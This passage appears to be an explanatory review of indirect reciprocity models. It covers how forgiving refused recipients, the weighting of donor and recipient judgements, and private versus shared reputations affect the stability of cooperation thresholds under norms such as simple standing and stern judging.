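Forgiving only sometimes yields a smaller gain. Suppose a community forgives a refused recipient with probability f, and Carol stays good when Alice fails to help her. The recovery time is then 2/(1 + f), and the error sensitivity is 1 + 3/(1 + f) if all three kinds of error are equally common. When f is one half, the error sensitivity is 3, the same as for the original leading eight without errors about recipients. A community that would forgive less than half the time, and misjudge recipients as often as donors, would cooperate more if it left recipients' reputations unchanged.

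## How does forgiving refused recipients weaken the deterrent against cheating?

Forgiveness shortens the time Bea spends with a bad reputation she did not deserve. It also shortens the time a donor spends with a bad reputation after refusing on purpose, so the donor has less to fear from refusing. Murase and Hilbe calculate how much this weakens the deterrent by comparing a donor who always follows the norm with one who cheats once.

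### The cost of cheating once

Suppose Alice and Carol are both good, and Alice is the donor. She should help Carol but refuses. After that, she follows the norm again. Everyone else always follows it, and errors are so rare that all her later partners are good.

Alice saves c by refusing. The community then judges her bad, because R1(G, G, D) = 0, and she stays bad for T rounds on average. In half of those rounds she is the recipient, and each time her partner refuses her and she misses out on b. In the other half she is the donor and pays c to help someone, but she would have paid that with a good reputation too. Her loss is therefore bT/2, and cheating does not pay if

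bT/2 > c

Her recovery time is the same as Bea's, T = 2 / [R1(B, G, C) + R2(G, B, D)]. Putting this into the inequality gives

b/c > R1(B, G, C) + R2(G, B, D)

The right-hand side is the stability threshold for norms that always condemn a donor for refusing a good recipient. The first entry is 1 under all the leading eight, because a bad donor regains a good reputation by helping. The second entry is 0 without forgiveness, which gives a threshold of 1, and 1 with forgiveness, which gives a threshold of 2.

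For example, if c = 1 and b = 1.5, Alice saves 1 by cheating but loses 1.5 on average in an unforgiving community. In a forgiving community she loses only 0.75, so she gains 0.25 overall. Every other donor has the same incentive to cheat, so cooperation is no longer stable.

If b is 3, Alice loses by cheating under either rule, but forgiveness cuts her net loss from 2 to 0.5. The threshold does not reflect the size of this loss, which may matter. Glynatsi and colleagues found that simple standing and stern judging have exactly the same threshold, although stern judging usually does better in evolutionary simulations. They suggest that it does better because players who depart from it fall further behind, on average, than players who depart from simple standing. If so, forgiveness could make a community more fragile even where b is well above 2c.

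### One penalty for mistakes and cheating

Bea helped someone, but an observer misread her action. Alice refused someone on purpose. Each of them faces T/2 refusals on average and loses bT/2. The community would like to reduce the harm to Bea, but Alice's equal loss is the penalty that deters donors from cheating.

The two losses are equal because Bea and Alice are in the same position once they have a bad reputation. Both meet good partners, and both help when they are donors. The recipient rule depends only on the two players' reputations and the donor's action. These are the same in both cases, so the same value of R2(G, B, D) applies to both women, and halving the harm to Bea also halves the penalty for Alice.

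A community could avoid this only with information that the model leaves out, such as whether a donor who failed to help had any money that day. In the model, a failed attempt to help looks exactly like a deliberate refusal.

In an unforgiving community, a player with a bad reputation can recover only by helping. Bea recovers this way, and so does Alice, who cheats only once, but persistent cheats stay bad. Forgiveness removes this safeguard because a player who never helps can become good again just by being refused.

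Harsher treatment of bad players does not solve the problem either. Glynatsi and colleagues let donors refuse a bad recipient and also give up some of their own payoff to reduce the recipient's by an amount β. The bad player then loses b + β in each encounter instead of b, which strengthens the deterrent. A forgiving community could use this to restore the penalty it had reduced. If β equals b, a bad player who is refused and punished with probability one half loses b on average, the same as from a certain refusal. But Bea loses that much too, so she is no better off than without forgiveness, and the donors who punish her also lose payoff.

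### Changes that do not weaken deterrence

Murase and Hilbe describe the conflict between correcting errors and deterring cheats as a "fundamental tradeoff". It arises because two entries, R1(B, G, C) and R2(G, B, D), appear both in the threshold and in the formula for χ, the number of refusals caused by one bad reputation. Raising either entry reduces χ but raises the threshold.

Three other entries affect the damage from errors but not the threshold. A community can set all of them to 1 without making cheating more attractive:

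- R1(G, B, D), so that donors keep their good reputation when they refuse a bad recipient
- R2(B, G, C), so that people can accept help from a bad donor without becoming bad
- R2(G, G, D), so that victims like Carol stay good

These entries determine what happens to other people, so they do not enter into Alice's calculation.

Forgiveness has a drawback but no benefit under the L′ norms, which blame donors for refusing bad recipients, and under forgiving norms with guilt by association. Forgiveness involves a trade-off only once a community has stopped bad reputations from spreading needlessly.

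The calculation differs slightly under norms that let bad donors refuse. Alice then saves c each time she is the donor while she is bad, so she loses b − c every two rounds instead of b. If T′ is the recovery time under such a norm, cheating fails when (b − c)T′/2 exceeds c, which gives a threshold of 1 + 2/T′ for b/c. With T′ = 2 the threshold is 2, which is why the 16 stable norms that forgive bad donors without an apology need b to be more than twice c. If the community also forgives refused recipients, T′ falls to 1 and the threshold rises to 3.

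Glaubitz and Fu found the same conflict in their model, and their thresholds are also 1 and 2 when the community is equally likely to revise the donor's and the recipient's reputation.

### Forgiving some of the time

A community could try to get the best of both by forgiving refused recipients only sometimes. Murase and Hilbe study this using a norm they call sL2, a version of one of the leading eight in which chance plays a part in some of the verdicts. It has four probabilities:

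| Probability | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | R1(G, G, D) | a good donor who refuses a good recipient stays good |
| p2 | R1(G, B, D) | a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good |
| p3 | R1(B, G, C) | a bad donor who helps a good recipient becomes good |
| p4 | R2(G, B, D) | a bad recipient becomes good after a good donor refuses them |

They set p2 to 1, so that justified refusals never damage a reputation, and obtain

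threshold = (p3 + p4) / (1 − p1)

error sensitivity = 1 + (3 − p1) / (p3 + p4)

The division by 1 − p1 accounts for the chance that a cheat goes unpunished. If the community excuses a third of unjustified refusals, a cheat faces the penalty only two-thirds of the time, and b has to be 1.5 times as large to deter her. Both formulas require p3 to be at least 1 − p1. The second also assumes that Carol stays good, that helping her does not make her bad by association, and that all three kinds of error are equally common.

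The table shows the effect of p4 alone, with p1 = 0 and p3 = 1.

| Chance of forgiveness, p4 | Refusals per bad reputation | Threshold | Error sensitivity | Threshold × (sensitivity − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 5/2 | 3 |

The last column is constant because p3 + p4 cancels when the two formulas are multiplied:

threshold × (sensitivity − 1) = (3 − p1) / (1 − p1)

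For a given p1, then, partial forgiveness moves the community along a fixed curve, on which a lower error sensitivity always comes with a higher threshold. The returns also diminish. Going from no forgiveness to one half lowers the sensitivity by 1, and going from one half to full forgiveness lowers it by only another 0.5, but each step raises the threshold by 0.5.

When b is between c and 2c, full forgiveness would destroy cooperation, but partial forgiveness is still useful. Cooperation requires b/c to exceed 1 + p4, where p4 is the probability of forgiving, so a community can forgive with any probability below b/c − 1. If b is 1.8c, it can forgive with any probability below 0.8.

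It is less clear whether a community should forgive refused recipients. The table counts errors in judging recipients, which the original leading eight never make. Compared with those norms, a community gains only if it forgives more than half the time, which is safe only when b is more than 1.5 times c. Forgiving exactly half the time weakens the deterrent without any gain. Both thresholds would be lower if the community made fewer mistakes about recipients than about donors.

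Murase and Hilbe infer that human norms may have evolved where helping brought only modest benefits, because costly apologies are common in many cultures and norms that demand them work at a lower b/c than norms that forgive without them. But norms that demand apologies are also stable when b is many times c, so finding them is only weak evidence that the benefits were modest.

### Excusing donors instead

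A community can also be lenient at an earlier stage, by excusing some donors for refusing. Suppose it excuses half of all unjustified refusals (p1 = 0.5), always accepts apologies (p3 = 1) and never forgives refused recipients (p4 = 0). The formulas then give a threshold of 2, the same as with full forgiveness of recipients, but an error sensitivity of 7/2 instead of 5/2. Excusing donors benefits someone who tried to help and failed, but not Bea, who did help and whom the observer misread.

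This comparison also counts errors that a community can avoid. A community that only excuses donors doesn't need to judge recipients, and without errors about recipients its sensitivity falls to 5/2. It then has the same threshold and sensitivity as a community that forgives every refused recipient. If mistakes about recipients are as common as other mistakes, forgiving recipients is no better than pardoning half of the donors who refuse without good reason.

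A community might also excuse some refusals and compensate by accepting fewer apologies. If p1 = 0.3, p3 = 0.7 and p4 = 0, the threshold returns to 1, but the error sensitivity is about 4.9, compared with 4 for the leading eight on the same count of errors. Errors do more damage on balance because, although the community excuses some people who failed by accident, everyone who does get a bad reputation keeps it longer.

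Recovery is much slower in Murase and Hilbe's other example. Bad donors refuse to help, and each refusal gives them a small chance of becoming good again. If the chance is one in ten, the threshold is only 1.1, so the norm deters cheats almost as well as the leading eight. But a bad reputation lasts 20 rounds on average, and each of those rounds ends in a refusal.

### Other conditions for stability

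Refusing a good recipient is only one way to break the norm. A bad donor can also refuse to apologise, and under a forgiving rule this is tempting, because the donor can wait for someone to refuse them and recover that way for free. The norm is stable only if

b/c > (2/T) / [R1(B, G, C) − R1(B, G, D)]

The numerator, 2/T, is the threshold that deters Alice from cheating once. Under the leading eight's donor rules the denominator is 1, so the threshold is the same as before. The threshold can be higher if the community often rejects apologies. Suppose the community accepts half of apologies, forgives half of refused recipients (p3 = p4 = 0.5), and never excuses cheats. A bad reputation then lasts two rounds if the bad player keeps trying to help, as it does under the leading eight, and a threshold of 1 would be enough to deter Alice from cheating. But because an apology now works only half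 the time, bad donors will not apologize unless b is more than twice c. Making apologies less reliable therefore does not offset the lost deterrent.

Good donors must also prefer to refuse bad recipients. They always do if refusing is at least as good for their reputation as helping, because refusing also saves them c. All the leading eight's donor rules meet this condition. If helping is better for their reputation, b/c must stay below an upper limit. The remaining conditions, which keep a population good, do not depend on b or c.

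### What the thresholds assume

The thresholds of 1 and 2 hold when errors are very rare. Frequent errors make cheating more attractive, because a donor who helps may get a bad reputation anyway and a donor who refuses may keep a good one. For simple standing and stern judging without any revision of recipients, Glynatsi and colleagues give the exact condition

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − μe)(1 − ε)]

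where μ is the chance that the community assigns the wrong reputation, μe is the chance that an attempt to help fails, and ε is the chance that observers mistake a refusal for help.

Their method also applies to the simplest forgiving rule, which gives every recipient a good reputation. A good reputation then matters only in the player's next round, and only if they are the recipient, so it is worth half as much as it is without forgiveness. This makes the threshold exactly twice as high at any error rate. If μ and μe are both 10% and observers never mistake a refusal for help, the threshold is about 1.4 without forgiveness and 2.8 with it. Frequent errors make forgiveness more valuable, but they also make its threshold harder to meet.

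Glynatsi and colleagues found that when errors are common, the leading-eight norm that stays stable over the widest range of conditions is "staying", which leaves a donor's reputation unchanged whenever the recipient is bad. Bad players who meet each other therefore remain bad, whereas under simple standing and stern judging they could become good by refusing each other. The longer wait for recovery adds to the penalty for cheating.

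Another assumption is that each player is equally likely to be the donor or the recipient. In real communities, some people mostly give and others mostly receive. If the rest of the population is unchanged, someone who is the recipient in three rounds out of four and has a bad reputation is refused an average of 3 times without forgiveness and 0.75 times with it. For someone who is the recipient in only one round out of four, the averages are 1/3 and 1/4. Forgiveness therefore makes the most difference to people who seldom get the chance to help, whether they lost their reputation by mistake or by cheating. People who mostly give are hard to deter under either rule. In the one-in-four case, b must exceed 3c without forgiveness and 4c with it.

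The model also has only two labels, so a first refusal counts the same as a fifth. A fuller record might let people forgive Bea sooner than a habitual cheat, but it would not help them with Alice, whose record was as clean as Bea's until she refused Carol. Glynatsi and colleagues note that models with more than two labels are much harder to analyse and leave them for later work.

Both sides of the trade-off depend on public assessment. Alice's penalty depends on every later partner knowing that she is bad, and Bea's quick recovery depends on everyone dropping their bad opinion of her at the same moment. Schmid and colleagues point out that the leading eight sustain cooperation less well when people judge for themselves on unreliable information. The calculation above does not apply in that setting, where Kobe University describes an unforgiving rule, recipient image scoring, as particularly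 effective.

The cheats in these models change only how they act, because one player cannot alter a public verdict. For the same reason, a forgiving community cannot become stricter one person at a time. If Dan thinks the community forgave Alice too soon and refuses to help her, he becomes bad himself for refusing a good recipient. A community that forgives too readily for its b/c would have to change its recipient rule together, and we cannot tell from the thresholds whether it would do so before cheats took over.

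## What if a community gives more weight to what people do than to how they are treated?

The thresholds of 1 and 2 hold when a community judges both players after every interaction, so that what Bob does as a donor counts as much as what happens to him as a recipient. Real communities may not weigh the two equally. Neighbours might talk mostly about who helped and who refused, and only occasionally about who went without help.

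Glaubitz and Fu added this possibility to the model from Murase and Hilbe's 2023 preprint, *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*. After each interaction, the community judges either the donor, with probability q, or the recipient, with probability 1 − q. Players still take both roles equally often, so q changes only how much each role counts toward their reputation.

The community judges people only by what they do when q is 1, as in the traditional models, and almost entirely by how others treat them when q is close to 0.

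### A player who never helps

Suppose Ed never helps anyone, while everyone else follows a cooperative norm and has a good reputation. Ed's reputation depends on the last time the community judged him. With probability q, it judged him as a donor and gave him a bad reputation because he had refused to help a good recipient. With probability 1 − q, it judged him as a recipient.

Under a forgiving recipient rule, R2(G, B, D) = 1, Ed always gets a good reputation when the community judges him as a recipient. If he was bad, his partner refused him and the community forgave him. If he was good, his partner helped him and he stayed good. He therefore has a good reputation a fraction 1 − q of the time, although he never helps anyone.

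Over one turn in each role, Ed earns (1 − q)b on average, and a player who follows the norm earns b − c. Ed does worse if

(1 − q)b < b − c

which simplifies to

b/c > 1/q

Glaubitz and Fu's text mistakenly gives Ed's payoff as qb. It should be (1 − q)b, the only payoff that yields their threshold of 1/q.

The table shows the result for three values of q. The payoffs are for b = 3 and c = 1, where a player who follows the norm earns 2.

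| Weight on donors, q | Share of time Ed is good | Ed's payoff | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.6 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 2.25 | 4 |

The middle row reproduces the threshold for equal weights. In the last row, Ed earns more than the people who help him, so other players would benefit from copying him.

The condition can also be written as q > c/b. The condition for image scoring has the same form, but there q is the chance of knowing a partner's reputation. The forms match because in both cases a defector gets help in the fraction 1 − q of encounters where the donor has nothing against him, either because the donor knows nothing about him or because the community has cleared his record.

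Under an unforgiving rule, Ed stays bad and earns nothing, so the threshold is 1 for any q.

The threshold stays at 1 even if the community hardly ever judges donors. Alice, who cheats once and then goes back to helping, shows why. The community notices her refusal only with probability q. If it does, she stays bad until it next judges her as a donor, which takes 2/q rounds on average, and she is refused in half of those rounds. So with probability q she faces an average of 1/q refusals, and her expected loss is b whatever q is. If q is 0.25, for example, her cheating has a 75% chance of going unnoticed and otherwise leads to four refusals on average.

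Forgiveness breaks this balance because the next judgement of either kind restores Alice's good reputation. This takes two rounds, however rarely the community judges donors. With probability q, she is refused help once on average, so her expected loss is only qb.

### The damage from mistakes

The long punishments that keep Alice cooperating in an unforgiving community also fall on Bea, who helped someone but was misjudged. She loses b/q on average from a mistaken bad reputation. Under a forgiving rule she loses b, because the next judgement of either kind restores her good reputation.

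These losses explain the cooperation levels that Glaubitz and Fu derived for rare errors. The table gives the share of interactions in which the recipient gets no help, where μa is the chance of a wrong verdict and μe is the chance that an attempt to help fails. Carol is the good recipient whom Alice meant to help. The last three columns assume that both errors are equally common and give this share as a multiple of their rate.

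| Refused bad recipients | Carol, after failed help | Cooperation lost | q = 0.8 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forgiven | stays good | μa + (1 + q)μe | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| forgiven | becomes bad | μa + 2μe | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| not forgiven | stays good | μa/q + 2μe | 3.25 | 4 | 6 |
| not forgiven | becomes bad | μa/q + (1 + q)μe/q | 3.5 | 5 | 9 |

Wrong judgements leave a share μa of the players with a bad reputation if the next judgement clears it, and a share μa/q if only a judgement of their own conduct can. Failed attempts to help immediately lower the cooperation rate by μe. When Alice tries to help Carol and fails, Alice also gets a bad reputation if the community judges her rather than Carol, which happens with probability q. If the rule gives Carol a bad reputation when she is the one judged, every failed attempt leaves one of them with a bad reputation.

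If each kind of error occurs 1% of the time and q = 0.25, donors help about 97.75% of the time under the first rule and about 94% under the third. The formulas hold only if errors are much rarer than judgements of donors. If q were also 0.01, μa/q would be 1, and reputations in an unforgiving community would carry almost no information.

An unforgiving community has no reason to judge recipients in this model. Its threshold is 1 whether or not it does, and its losses are smallest, at three times the error rate, when q is 1. When q is lower, it judges some people who have done nothing, and those judgements can introduce mistakes but correct few.

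A forgiving community gains from judging recipients if Carol stays good. Its loss is (2 + q) times the error rate, so lowering q from 1 towards 0 reduces the loss from 3 towards 2 times the error rate. But q has to stay above c/b, or Ed and people like him take over. If b is 3c, q must exceed one third, so the loss stays above about 2.33 times the error rate. That is a reduction of less than a quarter compared with judging donors alone. If the community marks Carol as bad, it gains nothing at any q and still faces the higher threshold.

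Changing the weight is a better way to be slightly lenient than forgiving at random. For example, suppose two communities both need b to exceed 1.25c. One puts a weight of 0.8 on donors and forgives every refused recipient, and it loses 2.8 times the error rate. The other judges both players after every interaction and forgives a quarter of refused recipients, and it loses 3.4 times the error rate by Murase and Hilbe's formula. The first does better because it judges recipients less often and so makes fewer mistakes about them. This advantage disappears when both communities need b to exceed 2c, because they are then effectively the same.

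### When there are many defectors

A threshold shows whether a cooperative community can resist a few people like Ed, but not what happens if a third of the population suddenly stops helping. To study larger shocks, Glaubitz and Fu compared the basins of attraction of the two kinds of rule. A rule's basin of attraction is the range of starting mixtures from which the players who follow the norm take over from those who never help. The larger the basin, the bigger the shock from which cooperation can recover.

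A simple case shows how q affects reputations. Let y be the share of players who follow the norm, and suppose everyone else always refuses to help. Donors are judged by simple standing, every recipient is judged good, and there are no errors. Followers then always have a good reputation. A defector has a bad reputation if he was last judged as a donor and his partner was good. This has probability qh, where h is the share of players with a good reputation.

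Only followers ever help, so a bad reputation costs a defector yb. On average, then, his refusals cost him yb × qh, while a follower spends ch on helping good recipients. Followers do better if

yqbh > ch, or y > c/(qb)

With b = 3 and c = 1, followers must make up more than 42% of the population if q is 0.8, and more than 67% if q is 0.5. If q is 0.25, no share is large enough.

In the same case, an unforgiving rule that leaves recipients' reputations alone requires y > c/b, or 33%, whatever q is. When the two kinds of judgement have equal weight, cooperation can therefore survive an influx of defectors amounting to two thirds of the population without forgiveness, but only one third with it.

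Glaubitz and Fu compared the rules numerically, for b = 2, c = 1 and an error rate of 1%, and also found that unforgiving rules have the larger basin. With errors, however, even this basin shrinks to nothing as q approaches 0, because the community misjudges people faster than it learns from their conduct.

Some entries of the recipient rule matter here even though they don't affect the threshold. If the community gives a bad reputation to good people whom a defector has refused, every defector damages the reputations of the followers he meets, and followers then start to refuse each other. This has little effect when defectors like Ed are one in a thousand players, but it has a large effect when they are a third of the population.

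### How the weight itself evolves

So far q has been fixed. Glaubitz and Fu also asked which q a population would end up with if people could move between communities with different values of q. They took the concept of gossip groups from *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin, 2022). Members of a gossip group share one opinion of each player, including players in other groups, but different groups may disagree. People play with members of all groups. Occasionally, someone compares payoffs with another player and may switch to that player's group, and is more likely to switch if the other player earns more.

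Whether a group grows depends on how its members are seen, both at home and outside. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and write g12 for the share of group 1 whom group 2 considers good, g11 for the share of group 1 whom group 1 itself considers good, and so on. If everyone helps those whom their own group considers good, group 1 grows when

(b − c)(g11 − g22) + (b + c)(g12 − g21) > 0

The first term covers help within each group, where each act leaves the group better off by b − c. The second covers help between groups. When someone in group 2 helps someone in group 1, group 1 gains b and group 2 loses c, so the gap between them shifts by b + c. A good reputation with the other group is therefore worth more than a good reputation within one's own.

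Kessinger and colleagues used this model for groups with different donor rules, none of which changed recipients' reputations. Glaubitz and Fu gave both groups the same rules but slightly different values of q. If the group with the larger q earns more, q rises by a small step, and if it earns less, q falls. Repeating this shows where q settles.

The answer depends on how a norm judges a good donor who helps a bad recipient, written R1(G, B, C). Glaubitz and Fu call a norm strict if this donor becomes bad and generous if the donor stays good. Four of the leading eight norms are strict, including stern judging, and the other four are generous, including simple standing.

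A community is strict or generous in how it judges Alice for helping Bob, and forgiving or unforgiving in how it judges Bob when Alice refuses him. The two distinctions are easily confused, but a community can be both strict and forgiving. Such a community condemns Alice for helping Bob, but restores his reputation as soon as she refuses him.

Under generous donor rules, q settles at the same intermediate value wherever it starts, so people end up judging others partly by what they do and partly by how they are treated.

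Strict donor rules also have an intermediate resting point, but below it there is a tipping point. If q starts above the tipping point, it moves to the resting point, and if it starts below, it falls to 0. At 0, people's conduct no longer affects their reputations, so no ratio of b to c is high enough to deter cheating, and defectors take over.

A strict community could collapse only if it began with most of the weight on how people are treated, or got there in one large jump. A community that judges only donors starts at q = 1, above any tipping point, so small steps take it to the resting point, where it stops.

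The intermediate resting point isn't necessarily safe either. While q evolves, everyone in the model follows the norm, so a weak deterrent doesn't hurt any group. q can therefore settle below c/b, and if the recipient rule is forgiving, the community is then vulnerable to even a single defector. This is true of both generous and strict donor rules. Glaubitz and Fu therefore say only that generous norms can sustain cooperation if b/c is high enough.

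### Why helping a bad recipient matters

In a community with a single set of opinions, R1(G, B, C) rarely applies, because good donors refuse bad recipients. With two groups, it applies whenever they disagree. Suppose Alice's group thinks Bob is good and Dan's group thinks he is bad. Alice helps Bob, as she should, but Dan's group sees a good donor helping a bad recipient. She keeps her good reputation with Dan's group if it is generous. If it is strict, she loses that reputation, and the two groups then disagree about Alice as well as Bob.

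This explains why the entry should affect the result, but not why q falls once it is below the tipping point. The evidence for that fall is computational. Glaubitz and Fu found the resting points and the tipping point from plots of which weights can displace which others. They first saw in simulations that the relative sizes of the groups do not affect the direction in which q moves. Their subsequent algebra for this relies on an equality that they state without proof. It also requires both groups to make up a real share of the population, so it doesn't show whether a single person with a new way of judging could start a group.

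Other work is more favourable to strict donor rules. Kessinger and colleagues found that stern judging outcompeted image scoring, shunning and simple standing. A group that used it could take over the population even if it began as a minority. This result is compatible with the earlier one because it concerns which donor rule wins when nobody judges recipients, while the earlier one concerns what happens to the weight once a donor rule is in place. Together, they mean that the rule most likely to win is also one under which the weight can collapse.

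Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) show in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* that strict rules also offer protection in games other than the donation game. In their model, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate, and everyone shares the same opinions. In one of the games, the stag hunt, each player does best by matching the other's action. Players who cooperate with everybody can invade all four generous norms of the leading eight in this game, but none of the strict ones.

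A bad player who wants to make amends cooperates, and in a stag hunt, a good partner then earns more by cooperating too than by refusing. A generous norm requires good players to refuse bad ones, but those who cooperate anyway don't lose their good reputation, so refusing is the worse choice. Under a strict norm, cooperating with a bad player gives the partner a bad reputation. The problem doesn't arise in the donation game, because refusing always saves c.

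Peña and colleagues also let the verdict on a player depend on what the partner did to that player, and checked all 1,048,576 combinations of an action rule and an assessment rule. When errors in judgement are very rare and attempts to cooperate never fail, 256 combinations are stable in every game the study considered. The simplest of the 256 is consistent standing, a strict member of the leading eight, which ignores the partner's action. The study does not quite test q, because its players always act and the community always judges them at least partly on what they did. Still, a community that shares its opinions can evidently do very well without considering how people are treated.

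Most of these results, including the threshold of 1/q, the losses from errors and the basins of attraction, depend on the assumption that everyone adopts one observer's verdict. The analysis of how q evolves relaxes this assumption only slightly, because opinions can differ between groups but not within them. Glaubitz and Fu describe the shared verdict as a significant assumption that need not hold. In their model, judging recipients only adds to an unforgiving community's mistakes. But in Kobe University's announcement, Tham says that when people form their own opinions, such judgements help to stop disagreements from spreading.

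Models with gossip groups also assume that people meet at random across all groups to give and receive help, but exchange opinions only within their own group. Glaubitz and Fu suggest that future models should allow intermediate levels of mixing for both. Kessinger and colleagues varied how often people interact with other groups, in communities that judge only donors. They found that cooperation becomes much harder to maintain as the number of groups grows, and that interacting mainly within one's own group helps.

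## What changes when observers disagree about who is good?

Under public assessment, Alice can safely refuse to help Bob when he is bad, because everyone who hears about it also knows that he is bad. Refusing is no longer safe when people form their own opinions. Suppose Alice once misread something Bob did and now thinks he is bad, while Chris, who is watching, thinks Bob is good. Alice follows the norm and refuses to help Bob. Chris also follows the norm, and changes his opinion of Alice from good to bad because she refused to help someone he considers good.

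*Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024) gives g − g₂ as the probability that a donor refuses a recipient whom a given observer thinks is good. Here g is the chance that an observer thinks a player is good, and g₂ is the chance that two observers both do. Under public assessment, g₂ equals g, so this never happens. If opinions are independent, g₂ is g² and the probability is g(1 − g), which is 9% when 90% of opinions are good.

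### How a disagreement spreads

The next time Chris is Alice's donor, he refuses to help her. Dan, who still thinks Alice is good, marks Chris as bad and may later refuse to help him. *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* describes how such disagreements can lead to a cascade of bad reputations and eventually to defection. How far the cascade goes depends on the donor rule.

Suppose Alice thinks Bob is good and helps him, while Chris thinks Bob is bad. Under simple standing, Chris still approves of Alice, because helping never damages a donor's reputation. Under stern judging, Chris marks her as bad. A donor who follows stern judging therefore loses the approval of everyone who disagrees with her about the recipient, whether she helps or refuses.

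Now let Chris and Dan both watch Alice, and suppose they disagree about Bob. Under stern judging, if she helps him, the one who likes Bob approves of her and the other condemns her. If she refuses, it is the other way round. In both cases they now disagree about Alice too. If they agree about Bob, they also agree about Alice, unless one of them makes a mistake. Let d be the chance that two observers disagree about a player, and e the chance that exactly one of them makes a mistake. In the long run,

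d = d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e

For any error rate e above zero, the only solution is d = 1/2. No matter how rare mistakes are, people eventually disagree as often as they agree, so one person's opinion doesn't help predict anyone else's.

Simple standing stops most of these disagreements from spreading. If Alice helps Bob, Chris and Dan both approve of her, whatever each of them thinks of Bob. A disagreement about Bob leads them to disagree about Alice only if she refuses to help him.

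### The leading eight under private assessment

In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested the leading eight norms with observers who form private opinions. They found that most of the norms were no longer stable once observers sometimes misread what they saw. Even when one of the norms evolved, frequent errors could reduce cooperation considerably. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* notes that a population can also split into camps that seldom help each other.

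The size of the loss depends on who sees which interactions. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, compared several arrangements in one framework. At one extreme, a single randomly chosen person watches each interaction, so two people's opinions of Bob rest on different events and are independent. In another arrangement, everyone watches every interaction but judges it separately. The table shows how often donors help if observers misjudge donors 2% of the time and attempts to help never fail. The figures follow from their equations, and the figure for simple standing when everyone watches is an approximation that applies when errors are rare.

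| Norm | Shared opinions | Everyone watches, judges separately | One person watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple standing | 98% | 96% | 87.5% |
| stern judging | 98% | 50% | 50% |

Pacheco and colleagues' simulations favoured stern judging because it always offers one good move and one bad one. This is a weakness when opinions are private, because observers who disagree about the recipient also disagree about which move is good.

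For simple standing with one observer per interaction, the share h of good opinions satisfies

h = (1 − μ) − (1 − 2μ)h(1 − h)

where μ is the chance of a misjudgement and h(1 − h) is the probability of the clash between Alice and Chris. The solution is

h = 1 / [1 + √(μ/(1 − μ))]

When μ is small, the loss of cooperation is about √μ, compared with about μ when opinions are shared.

### Why independent opinions make cooperation unstable

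Murase and Hilbe proved that if observers' opinions are statistically independent, no norm that helps good recipients and refuses bad ones can keep out players who act differently. So even if a cooperation rate of 87.5% is acceptable, it cannot be evolutionarily stable.

Suppose Alice is deciding whether to help Bob while Chris watches. Her later payoff depends on what Chris thinks of her, because he may be the next donor she meets. She would like to help Bob if Chris thinks Bob is good and might prefer to refuse if Chris thinks he is bad. But if their opinions are independent, she cannot infer Chris's view of Bob from her own. Her own view therefore gives her no reason to treat Bob differently from anyone else, so she does best to help everybody or nobody.

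Whether Alice should help everyone or no one depends on how much helping improves her reputation. Under simple standing, with one observer and 2% misjudgements, helping raises the chance that the observer thinks she is good by 0.84. This is the 87.5% chance that the observer thinks the recipient is good, multiplied by 0.96 to allow for errors. Alice should therefore help everyone if b exceeds about 1.19c, and no one if b is lower. Under stern judging, helping improves her reputation with the half of the observers who think the recipient is good and damages it with the other half. She gains nothing on average, so she should never help.

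Chris's position leads to the same conclusion, because he cannot see Alice's opinions. A player who follows the norm looks the same to him as one who helps at random equally often. Random helpers therefore have the same reputation and payoff as followers, so selection does not remove them. Murase and Hilbe note that this argument still applies when random helpers are common.

The proof covers only populations with at most two kinds of player, so it does not rule out cooperation altogether. Earlier models suggest that followers of simple standing and people who help everyone can coexist and together resist defectors. Murase and Hilbe say it is unknown whether such a mixture could survive a wider range of competitors.

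### Why simple standing can still be stable

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) showed that cooperation can be evolutionarily stable when people assess each other privately, under simple standing but never under stern judging. They assumed that everyone watches the same interactions, so opinions formed separately can still agree. This explains the apparent contradiction with Murase and Hilbe's proof.

Murase and Hilbe measure agreement by h_G, the chance that Chris thinks Bob is good, given that Alice does. h_G is 1 if opinions are shared, and falls to h, the overall chance that Chris thinks Bob is good, if they are independent. Under simple standing, when everyone watches and 2% of judgements are wrong, h is about 0.96 and h_G about 0.98.

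This small difference has a large effect on the rare occasions when Alice thinks Bob is bad. In those cases, Chris would still think Bob was good 96% of the time if opinions were independent, but he does so only about half the time when everyone watches.

The half comes from the two ways bad opinions arise, which are equally common when errors are rare. Either Alice alone misread Bob, and nearly everyone else thinks he is good, or Bob misread somebody, refused that person, and so lost his good reputation with nearly everyone. In Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's approximation, when 2% of judgements are wrong, about 2% of players have lost their reputation in the second way, and only about 4% of observers think well of them.

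This determines when Alice should follow the norm. If she thinks Bob is good, nearly everyone agrees. Refusing him would save c but cost her a good reputation worth b, so she helps if b exceeds c. If she thinks Bob is bad, half of the observers disagree, and helping him would keep their approval. The other half will approve of her under simple standing whatever she does. Helping Bob is therefore worth b/2, and she refuses him only if b/2 is less than c. Simple standing is stable when

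1 < b/c < 2

Above the upper limit, reputation is so valuable that Alice does better to help even people she thinks are bad, in case others think they are good. Players who help everyone can then spread, which removes the punishment that keeps defectors out. Simple standing has no such limit under public assessment.

Stern judging has no stable range, even though everyone sees the same events. Disagreements spread under this rule until Alice's opinion no longer predicts Chris's, so h_G and h are both one half. This agrees with Murase and Hilbe's proof, which rules out stable cooperation when opinions are independent. Cooperation needs correlated opinions, and simple standing keeps them correlated when people watch the same interactions, but stern judging does not.

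The positive result assumes that everyone uses the same assessment rule. Murase and Hilbe warn that a player with a different rule might still invade.

Talking about people is another way to bring opinions together. In a model by Kawakatsu and colleagues, which Murase and Hilbe also analyse, players observe each other separately and then copy some of each other's opinions. Gossip of duration τ changes the level of agreement according to

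1 − h_G = (1 − h)e^(−τ)

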